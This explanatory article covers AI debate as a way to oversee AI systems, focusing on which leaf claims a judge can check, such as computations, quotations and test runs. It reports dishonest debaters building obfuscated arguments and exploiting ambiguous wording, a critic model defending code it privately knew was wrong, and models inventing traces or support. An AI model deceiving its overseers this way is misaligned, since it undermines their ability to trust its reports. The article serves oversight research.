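# Which Leaf Claims Can the Judge of an AI Debate Verify Directly?

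## What is a leaf claim, and why does the verdict rest on it?

AI debate is an experimental method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who knows less than they do and decides which of them won. In a recursive debate, the debaters split the question into smaller claims, pick one they disagree on, and split that one in turn, until they reach a claim the judge can rule on without hearing further argument. Researchers draw these claims as a tree with the original question at the root, so the final claim is called a leaf. The judge's ruling on the leaf decides who wins the whole debate.

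The method addresses an incentive problem. *Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, illustrates it with a physicist who is paid to answer a layperson's questions. If the pay depends on how good the answers look to the layperson, the physicist has little reason to be careful or even right. An AI system that learns from human approval is in the same position once it knows more than the people who approve. A second expert who gains by exposing the first one's errors gives the first a reason to be careful and right, as long as the layperson can tell a real error from a false accusation. In a recursive debate, the layperson has to do this when judging the leaf claim.

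### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules of the game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because the game is zero-sum, neither debater benefits from letting the other's false statement pass. During training, the debaters, which can be two copies of one model, play many such games and learn from the results. The method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings.

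The first example is a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters leave out many other relevant considerations, such as the beaches, the Alaskan summer and the existence of Hawaii. A debater who switched to Hawaii during the debate would be admitting defeat.

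All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree too large to show to anybody, and a debate follows a single path down it. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is evidence about the whole tree if two strong opponents chose it. They compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on an astronomical number of possible games. A novice who can count the score at the end of one game between strong players still learns something about who played better.

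In theory, debate lets a judge check answers to much harder problems. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. With a single AI, this judge can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct solution may be hard to find but is quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

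### Counting primes

Counting primes is the simplest example of the recursion. In Irving and colleagues' version, Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to some huge number. She also states how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points to the part with a wrong count, and they continue until the range is a single number, which the judge checks for primality. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds, and before that final check the judge only has to add and subtract.

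Barnes and colleagues use a range small enough to work through by hand, and their debate stops shortly before it reaches a single number. Alice, again the dishonest debater, claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater objects, because there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20 | 9 | 8 |
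| 2 | up to 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | above 5, up to 10 | 2 | 1 |

Alice has to include one extra prime somewhere, so she claims there are five primes from 1 to 10. That leaves four from 11 to 20, which is correct, so the honest debater challenges the lower half. There, Alice claims three primes up to 5, which is also correct, and two from 6 to 10. The dispute is now only about the numbers from 6 to 10. The judge can test all five, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules against Alice, so she loses the whole debate about the primes up to 20.

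Now suppose that the judge, in a hurry, mistakes 9 for a prime. The judge then counts two primes in the range, and Alice wins the round. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate, so the official result is that there are nine primes up to 20. The true counts for the other ranges in the tree can't correct this error, because the judge never ruled on them. In a training game, Alice also gets the reward, and training makes her slightly more likely to lie in the same way next time.

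Even when the judge rules correctly on a leaf, how much the ruling tells us about the root depends on how well the debaters searched for a flaw. Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described one debater as having a tree in mind while the other walks through it looking for a flawed leaf. If that walk ends at a sound leaf, she said, an onlooker can be confident about the whole tree. This inference requires an opponent who can tell which branch contains a flaw. If the honest debater cannot tell which half of Alice's range contains the error and guesses, he is right half the time in each round. He then reaches the false leaf in one game out of four in the small example, and in about one in a billion in the thirty-round game with a single surplus prime to find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, report that dishonest debaters can often deliberately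 build arguments with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. They call these obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a random search is to find a false claim. In its example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by arguing that most published papers in the field are correct and support it. She puts the share at two thirds. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, the true share is at most half, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from those she counts on her side, without knowing which ones she misdescribed, and his chance of finding one of them is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four. If Alice had instead relied on 50 papers out of 99, a single false one would overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the paper's rules, she would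 lose at once for offering such a fragile argument.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. They prove that over *d* rounds Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*, or 1 in 64 for three rounds with ρ = 4. A single sound leaf is therefore weak evidence that the answer is true, and the debaters have to repeat the game on the order of ρ^*d* log *n* times for a problem of size *n*. Li and colleagues also prove that when every step of the argument is that fragile, a protocol that can only put questions to the judge, with no insight into how the judge thinks, cannot use many fewer than ρ^*d* questions.

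These results are about reaching the right leaf, and they assume the judge can answer correctly there. Li and colleagues formally define a leaf as a subproblem whose correct answer equals the judge's reply to a single question. This definition rules out errors like that of the judge who took 9 for a prime.

### When does a debate stop?

The judge in the holiday debate could have ruled much earlier. Bali looked like the obvious choice after the opening answers, and Alaska did after the passport objection. Both times the judge would have felt confident while missing a relevant fact. For this reason, Irving and colleagues end a debate when a debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide.

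Under this rule, a leaf differs from a claim that merely looks easy because an opponent who would have gained from an objection did not think one would work. The lack of an objection is good evidence for the claim only if the opponent is a good debater. The rule also assumes that arguments run out. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the method is failing. Irving and colleagues propose measuring this by asking for the judge's opinion after every few statements. In a comment under the post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah describes the worst case, in which every argument, honest or not, has a reply that sounds decisive. Honest and dishonest play then look alike, and whoever speaks last can win.

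Later designs use a fixed depth. Barnes and colleagues lower a counter by one in each round, and when it reaches zero the judge rules on whatever claim the debaters have reached. Li and colleagues set the number of rounds before the start. A depth limit restricts the length of a debate and prevents stalling, but it doesn't make the last claim checkable. If the thirty-round prime debate had to stop after ten rounds, the judge would have to rule on a range of about a million numbers. Designers who use a depth limit assume that the claims become easy enough to check before the debate ends, and they need a separate reason to believe this.

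Irving and colleagues propose a partial remedy for questions that need more rounds than the limit allows. The judge should reward a debater who says that the debate is too short to settle the question and can defend that answer. Suppose the question is who wins a long board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice may claim that 100 moves will not settle it. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob has not won by the hundredth move, Alice has defended her claim.

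Barnes and colleagues also end a debate early when no disputed objections remain. Their instructions tell the judge to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded, though Barnes and colleagues add that they are fairly sure this is wrong. Debaters sometimes concede for tactical reasons. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance of success than that, whether or not it is true, and the honest debater will concede it unless disputing it would improve on their current position.

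By the end of 2020 the group had found another problem. When a randomly chosen debater picks the next claim, a dishonest debater can return to the same question at every opportunity, so the debate never reaches anything the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano's solution is to ask both debaters after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to go deeper. If neither would, the debate ends there. This is close to the original rule, because the debaters' own view of their prospects again determines where the leaf is.

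### What a leaf has to satisfy

Shah's comment also explains what debate assumes about its leaves. Under "weak factored cognition", every question with a correct answer has some tree of smaller questions in which a person can verify the answer at each leaf, and each answer higher up given the answers below it. The person must also never accept a wrong answer on the basis of right ones. The debaters have to find this tree, while the judge only checks it. A leaf is therefore directly checkable if the judge can decide it with their own time, knowledge and trusted tools, without taking a debater's word. The debate literature contains three conditions for this, though no single paper lists them together.

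The debaters must not be able to fake what the judge looks at. Some questions come with more material than a person can take in, such as a gigantic photograph of the sky, so the debaters reveal small pieces of it. Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if a revealed piece cannot be a lie. It is useless, they write, to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails "if the coin is never revealed". The claim about the coin is short and precise, and anyone who could see the coin could settle it, but a judge who cannot see it has no way to check. Further recursion does not help, because the claim has no smaller parts. A simple claim is therefore not always checkable. In an experiment by the same group, two debaters argued over which handwritten digit an image showed and uncovered it one pixel at a time. The dishonest debater could pick misleading pixels but could not invent any. Barnes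 and colleagues give the judge a similar guarantee for text by letting a debater refer to an earlier passage by a number, which the judge can trust to lead to the actual wording.

The claim must also have only one meaning when the judge reads it on its own. Alice's last claim about the primes was originally that there are two "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but Alice has then counted 5 in both parts of the range, and the parts no longer support a total of five. If it excludes 5, the parts fit together but the claim is false. She needs one meaning for the leaf and the other for the sum, and a judge who sees only the leaf will not notice. The honest debater stops her by cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of Alice saved at an earlier point. The copy does not know how the debate continued, and its answer commits her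 to "above 5 and up to 10". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a developer would need to show that a system trained by debate is safe, and lists shifting definitions among the threats to that argument. Barnes and colleagues let the judge consult earlier rounds for context, which helps, but the judge then has to do some of the reading that recursion should save.

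The remaining condition concerns the judge's errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the course of training, so a judge who once hastily takes 9 for a prime does limited harm. But a judge who firmly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 times 13) will give the same wrong ruling every time the question comes up, even if the debate is repeated. They therefore ask for a bound on the judge's systematic error, and another on the gap between the human judge and any AI model that stands in for one. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of their argument to secure. Low error rates on everyday questions are only limited reassurance because, as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) notes, trained debaters may concentrate on strange questions where people err more often.

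### Five kinds of leaf

Debaters can offer five kinds of claim as leaves, and the judge handles each kind differently. To check a computation, the judge repeats it or runs a trusted program, as with the five numbers from 6 to 10. To check a quotation, the judge compares it with the source text or relies on a program that has done so.

To verify a citation, the judge must find out whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. This is not always enough. In Li and colleagues' example, each subclaim states that a certain paper both supports Alice and is correct, and looking up the paper settles only part of that. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), nobody in the debate can search for anything, so a judge prompt says to count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced published result without proving it. The prompt also warns that the debater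 may cite results that do not exist.

The judge checks an observation by looking at the thing itself, or at a record that neither debater could have altered, such as a revealed pixel. For an intuition, the judge relies only on their own sense of what is true or better, as someone does when choosing between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali.

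## Which computations and logical steps can a judge check?

A single step of a computation is the strongest candidate for a leaf, because a fixed rule determines it and anyone who applies the rule correctly gets the same result. A judge who could never run the whole computation can still check one step. The debaters can narrow a claim about the whole computation down to one step by repeatedly halving it, as they did with the range of primes.

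### Halving a computation

Irving and colleagues described this halving protocol as a way to check long simulations. Alice claims that a program arrives at a certain result after *T* steps, and she states the machine's configuration at the midpoint. A configuration is a complete record of the machine's state at one moment, including its memory and its place in the program, so it determines everything the machine does next. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half until only one step is left. The judge then applies the program's rule once and compares the result with the configuration Alice gave.

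Suppose a program starts with the number 1 and at each step doubles the current number and adds 1. After eight steps it reaches 511, but Alice claims it reaches 527.

| Round | Steps in dispute | Alice's claim | Her midpoint | True midpoint | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8 | 1 becomes 527 | 31 | 31 | second half |
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 31 becomes 527 | 131 | 127 | first half |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 31 becomes 131 | 65 | 63 | first half |

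This leaves Alice's claim that 31 becomes 65 in one step. The judge works out that 2 × 31 + 1 is 63, so Alice loses.

If Alice's final configuration is false, Bob wins whichever midpoints she chooses. He can run the program himself, so he knows whether each midpoint is true. If it is true, he disputes the second half, and if it is false, he disputes the first. The disputed stretch therefore always begins with a true configuration and ends with a false one, so the last remaining step must be wrong. If Alice is honest, every step is right and Bob loses whichever half he picks.

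For a program of 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, the disputed stretch is 524,288 steps after one round, 1,024 after ten, and a single step after twenty. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of *T*, so doubling the number of steps adds only one round.

The judge also has to read the midpoints, which can take more work than checking the final step. After 2^20 steps, the number in the doubling program has more than 300,000 digits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) puts the judge's work on the order of *S* log *T*, where *S* is the size of a configuration. Halving therefore suits computations that take a long time but need little memory.

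### What doubly-efficient debate adds

The 2018 theory put no limit on the debaters' computing power, so a protocol could count as sound even if the honest debater could win only by searching every possible solution, which no real model could do. Doubly-efficient debate keeps the judge's work small and also limits the honest debater's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater can win with work on the order of *T* log *T*, little more than running the computation once. This holds even if the dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power.

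The new protocols also reduce human effort. In the 2018 result, the number of human judgements could grow as a power of *T*, but in the new protocols it stays the same however long the computation is, according to the conference version of the paper (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024).

In one of these protocols, Alice writes out the complete transcript of the computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong, so no halving is needed. The judge checks that step by reading only the entries it depends on. For a program of 2^20 steps, this takes one objection instead of twenty rounds, and nobody has to read a whole configuration. The protocol relies on cross-examination, because independent copies of Alice must all give the same transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such rules to train a model that drafts contracts. A person would read only a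 small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, however long it was.

The theorems cover only computations that people could check by reading the whole transcript, given enough patience. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. A very capable system may reach an answer by a route for which no transcript is short enough to read. If the theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited power in order to cover such cases, obfuscated arguments become a problem again.

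### When a step is a question for people

Some steps in a computation call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. In the theory, the program gets these judgements by querying a human oracle, a black box that returns people's answers. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the protocols would need no changes, and a leaf would be either one machine step or one question to a person.

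In practice, people disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Irving and colleagues had already seen that halving fails when steps are random. If a simulation tosses a fair coin twenty times and Alice reports twenty heads, a judge who checks any single toss finds nothing wrong, even though the chance of twenty heads is about one in a million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by drawing the outcome at random instead of letting Alice choose it. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, for example three quarters. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part. If the result is at most three quarters, the answer counts as a yes. The result is random as long as one debater is honest, so Alice can cheat only by misstating the probability.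 Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge her figure. The judge then asks many people the question and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Under the plan, Alice must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves one out and estimates a three-quarters probability that a person would agree it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether it does, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

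This kind of leaf establishes how people answer a question, not whether the study is flawed. If most raters share a misconception about methodology, Alice wins by predicting it accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when the human answers are wrong on some questions.

The guarantee also depends on how much the result changes when people's answers shift slightly, which the paper measures with a number *K*. If the probability of a yes shifts by at most ε on every question, the probability of the final result shifts by less than *K* times ε. In the worst case *K* is about as large as *T*, because tiny errors at every step can add up. The number of answers the judge needs grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

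Even for *K* = 1, the published rule requires the judge to collect about 20 million answers (192 × 150² × ln 100) to settle one disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely use the smallest numbers that would work, and the result is about how the required work grows with the length of the computation. Still, nobody could follow the rule as written with human raters.

### Checking a single inference

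The judge can sometimes check a logical step, like a machine step, without understanding what it is about. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow it to a short argument: the free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore this free functor is unique. These terms come from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and the judge knows none of them. Alice accepts the first three statements and says the last one is false.

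The judge can still rule against Alice, because the argument has a familiar form. If the winner is the eldest child of a mayor, there is only one mayor, and nobody has two eldest children, then there is only one winner. Alice also can't reject one of the earlier statements, because she began the debate by saying where the first flaw was and so accepted everything before it.

The judge has checked only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The judge relies on the premises because Alice accepted them even though she would have gained by refuting one. The unfamiliar words can also hide a change of meaning. In category theory, "unique" usually means unique up to isomorphism, so two left adjoints of the same functor can be different objects with the same structure. A judge who takes "unique" to mean "exactly one" would accept a false reading of the conclusion. Irving and colleagues expect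 their example to make readers uneasy and ask whether a debater could sneak in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

A debater may also fail to examine the decisive step. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes pilot debates in which one model solved a mathematics problem and another reviewed the solution. In one, the solver asserted that a certain ratio is largest when a sequence falls in a straight line. The reviewer accepted this claim and checked the arithmetic. The final number was right, but neither model had verified the step it depended on.

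A proof checker verifies logical steps mechanically. In the programming language Lean, for example, a program accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed rules. A judge who trusts the program doesn't need to read the proof, but someone still has to read the statement it proves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean version of their theorem about human answers. It differs slightly from the printed protocol, taking random numbers from outside the debate and using different constants. They advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the Lean version. Lean's acceptance of the proof is strong evidence for the theorem as written in Lean, but a reader must compare the two versions to see how far that evidence supports the printed one.

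### Tests and traced code

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If the expected output is right, a pass shows only that the program works on that input, while a single failure proves the program wrong. This suits debate because Bob may need a lot of skill to find a failing input, but once he has named one, the judge only needs to run the program on it.

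Elasky and colleagues studied a harder version of this task, in which the judge could see the program but worked through it without running it. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and then both made two rounds of speeches. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued alone. The judge ruled on the whole solution, so these debates were not recursive, but a recursive debate could end on the kind of claim the critic makes when it names a failing input or a broken step.

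The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also had a model review the judges' correct verdicts and record how often the judge had done some checking of its own.

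| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Own checking in consultancy | Own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
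| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic told it. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The figures for checking are rough because no human had reviewed the model's labels.

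Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, yet it misjudged only 8.3% of the proposed solutions in debate, compared with 19.2% in consultancy. A judge can therefore check solutions to problems that it could rarely solve. Debate helps less as the judge improves. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge found more of the errors without a critic. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge gained only 7.3 points, an estimate that Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable.

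Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment, and later speeches rarely changed a verdict. This makes sense for a checkable leaf claim, because the judge needs to hear about a failing input only once.

### How a concrete check helps, and how it goes wrong

One programming problem in the study is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejects *s* only if it is less than *n*. Judging the program alone, the Qwen judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved it. After the debate, the same judge worked out the correct minimum and built a test that neither debater had run, with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. It traced the program on this test, found that it outputs "Yes" and a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5, and correctly rejected the solution.

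Elasky and colleagues present this case as a success for the critic, but the full transcript shows that the critic had declared the solution correct. While preparing its speech, it noticed the true minimum and saw that the program would fail on *n* = 2 and *s* = 2, but it defended the solution anyway because its instructions told it to stand by its position. The critic's private notes on the error leaked into the debate, and the proposer's reply mentions the failing input. The judge may well have got the idea for its test from these notes, which the critic never meant to present. The case supports giving judges concrete inputs to check, but it is little evidence that the critic had good incentives.

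Critics also make up objections. In another debate, a critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that lowers a counter, and reported an output of −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. In a puzzle debate, a critic claimed that a 6 in the proposer's grid was a 7, and stood by this even after the proposer quoted the row. Critics rejected correct solutions in 3.0 to 10.7% of the programming debates, but in at most 1.7% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule for a puzzle is easy to test against the examples, whereas a false trace looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run the program.

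The judge can invent support too. In a debate with the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's program fails when the input is 0. The judge drew up a table in which the program handles this input with a special case that it doesn't actually contain, and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

The stronger Qwen judge made the opposite error on a program that passed all ten tests and that both debaters had called correct. It claimed that one line would overwrite the end of a list, although the line directly above prevents this. It then traced the same example twice and got two different wrong results. Elasky and colleagues suspect that instructing the judge to verify the solution independently and look for a failing input encouraged it to invent one.

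Running the program would have exposed the false traces of the counter, the special case and the overwritten list, because each was a claim about what a program does on a given input. A character-by-character comparison would have settled the argument over the 6 and the 7. But the judge had to check these claims with its own unreliable reasoning. A judge with a trusted way to run code could treat them as leaf claims.

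### When the computation answers a different question

Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether that output answers the original question. A test meant to check this can be wrong. For example, one task in BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python problems, asks for a series of values covering a range of dates, including both end dates. A range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten values, but the task's test would expect nine because it subtracts the start date from the end date.

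| Program | Number of values | What the task asks for | What the test expects | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end − start | 9 | 10 | 9 | pass |
| end − start + 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | fail |

A judge who relies on the test approves the wrong program and rejects the right one, even though the computer runs the test correctly. In Elasky and colleagues' debates on this task, both debaters wrote programs that returned ten values. The judge approved both programs, but they failed the test. In a later corrected version of the benchmark, the group reworded the task to match the test.

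Such conflicts are common in this benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks and found 552 that could reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. In an earlier experiment on the uncorrected benchmark, judges approved 90% of the test-failing solutions when they saw a debate, but only 30% when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to the faulty tasks and tests. The CodeContests+ results also use tests to determine which solutions are correct, so they depend on those tests being better, which Elasky and colleagues believe they are.

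The halving protocol has the same limitation. Alice, Bob and the judge all receive the program before the debate starts, and at the final step the judge can check only whether Alice reported the program's result correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider the case where nobody supplies a program. For example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice has to write the plan, justify each part, and carry it out. Bob can attack both the plan and its execution. If he objects that exam results are a poor measure of learning, the judge has no computation to repeat and must ask people whether they are.

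## What does a verified quotation prove?

When a debate is about a long document, the debaters can end it on a quotation. A program can confirm that the document contains the quoted words, so the judge doesn't have to read it. A quotation is verified if it passes this check before the judge sees it. The check takes little compute and is hard to cheat, but it covers only the wording, and a debater can defend a wrong answer with a genuine quotation.

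Researchers have tested quotations mainly in hidden-passage experiments, in which the debaters can read a short story and the judge can't. The judge sees a question about the story and two possible answers, and each debater argues for one of them, quoting the story in support. The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The hidden story stands in for whatever a strong AI might know that its judge doesn't. Other people have read each story in full and agreed on the answer, so the researchers can count how often the judge is right.

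The judge in these debates rules on the whole exchange, so the debates are not recursive. The results show how well judges decide with the help of quotations, but not how often they rule correctly on a single quotation.

### How the check works

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a simple way to verify quotations. A debater model puts each quotation between tags so that a program can find it. The program searches the story for the exact wording and relabels the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations, not text in ordinary quotation marks. Because the wording must match exactly, a quotation with a harmless copying error is labeled unverified, just as an invented one is. Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much a debater could quote, but would have added one if a debater had tried to quote the entire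 story.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a looser check that ignores punctuation and capitalization when comparing a quotation with the story. Human judges saw verified quotations highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow.

A match shows that the quoted words appear in the story in that order. The judge can rely on this without trusting either debater, so "the story contains these words" is a good leaf claim. But to win, a debater usually also needs the judge to accept that the words support an answer, and a program that compares text cannot check this.

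Even the wording of a verified quotation can mislead. Suppose a story contains the sentence "No, guards were posted at the gate", and a debater quotes it as "No guards were posted at the gate". Khan and colleagues' program ignores punctuation, so it would verify this quotation even though it means the opposite of the original. A program that kept the punctuation would catch the change, but it would also reject honest quotations with a misplaced comma. Both programs would verify "she stole the money" taken from "nobody believed that she stole the money", because the debater copied those four words exactly.

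The program also doesn't check who is speaking or whether they mean it, so a character's lie, a sarcastic remark and a plain statement by the narrator all count as matches. Outside fiction, the judge also has to ask whether the quoted source is right.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a debate in which both sides quote the same sentence. In the story, an automated alien ship is carrying off a group of people and tells them that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. The debate is about the ship's main concern. The correct answer is to deliver the people unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer has them going unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine, but it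 fits both answers. The reply to this argument includes a more useful quotation, in which the ship says that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

The writer who defends the correct answer also objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, because it is a claim about the whole text. A program could search the story for the words "bounty hunter" and report that they don't occur. That report would be a good leaf too, but the story could still describe bounty hunters in other words.

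### The experiments with human debaters

The first experiments in this series only partly hid the story from the judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers each argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters and selected one to three supporting snippets from the story. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, then had 90 seconds with the story. Clicking on a snippet highlighted it in the story, so judges could check its wording and context.

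One group of judges saw only the story, a second also saw the snippets from both sides, and a third saw the snippets and the arguments. Judges were most accurate when they saw the snippets without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. Quotations therefore helped, even though writers were assigned to defend a wrong answer half the time. In a follow-up survey, workers who said they had read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who had not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference.

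One reason may be that a snippet took a hurried judge to a useful part of the story. If so, we can infer less from the result about judges who see only the snippet. The snippets could be weak evidence when read alone. One question is how a retired space pilot shows humility, and the wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer supports it by quoting a genuine line about how the pilot would have preferred a more tangible reward. This could show indifference to prestige, as the writer claims, or just a wish for money. None of the writer's three snippets describes how the pilot behaved at the banquet.

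The second experiment added written counterarguments with further snippets, and gave judges up to five minutes per judgement. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group. The table shows their results under payment rules that only mildly encouraged them to abstain when unsure.

| What the judge saw | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
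| Story, snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| The same, with counterarguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The differences between judges who saw arguments and those who didn't were not statistically significant. All the judges saw snippets, so this experiment tested the effect of the arguments, not of the quotations.

Later experiments hid the story from judges completely. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Michael (2024), describes the first of these, which his group ran with people in 2023. The group hired half of New York University's debate team and let the debaters use "certified quotes" from the story. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which one debater argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. Judges in the earlier experiments could skim the story,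 so they had less to gain from debaters, which may explain part of the contrast. The 2023 result shows the value of having an opponent, but it does not isolate the value of certifying the quotations.

### The experiments with AI debaters

Radhakrishnan trained debaters and a judge together, all versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2, on 1,586 questions and tested them on 500 others. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a second judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67%. By the end of training, the judge that read the debate was therefore about 11 percentage points more accurate. In this version the debaters never saw each other's arguments, so they could try to anticipate a misleading quotation but could not reply to it. The comparison doesn't measure how much the check itself contributed, because the first judge read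 checked quotations and the second read no quotations at all.

Khan and colleagues let the debaters answer each other over three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Their best debaters used GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
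| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap. In a survey by Khan and colleagues of their human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

To measure how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues ran the debates again with a model judge. Some debaters could only quote, some could only argue, and others could do both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Without quotations, a debater with a wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one. This fits the earlier finding that snippets helped human judges and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues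 still kept the arguments in their main experiments because a debate made up only of quotations is unnatural for people to read.

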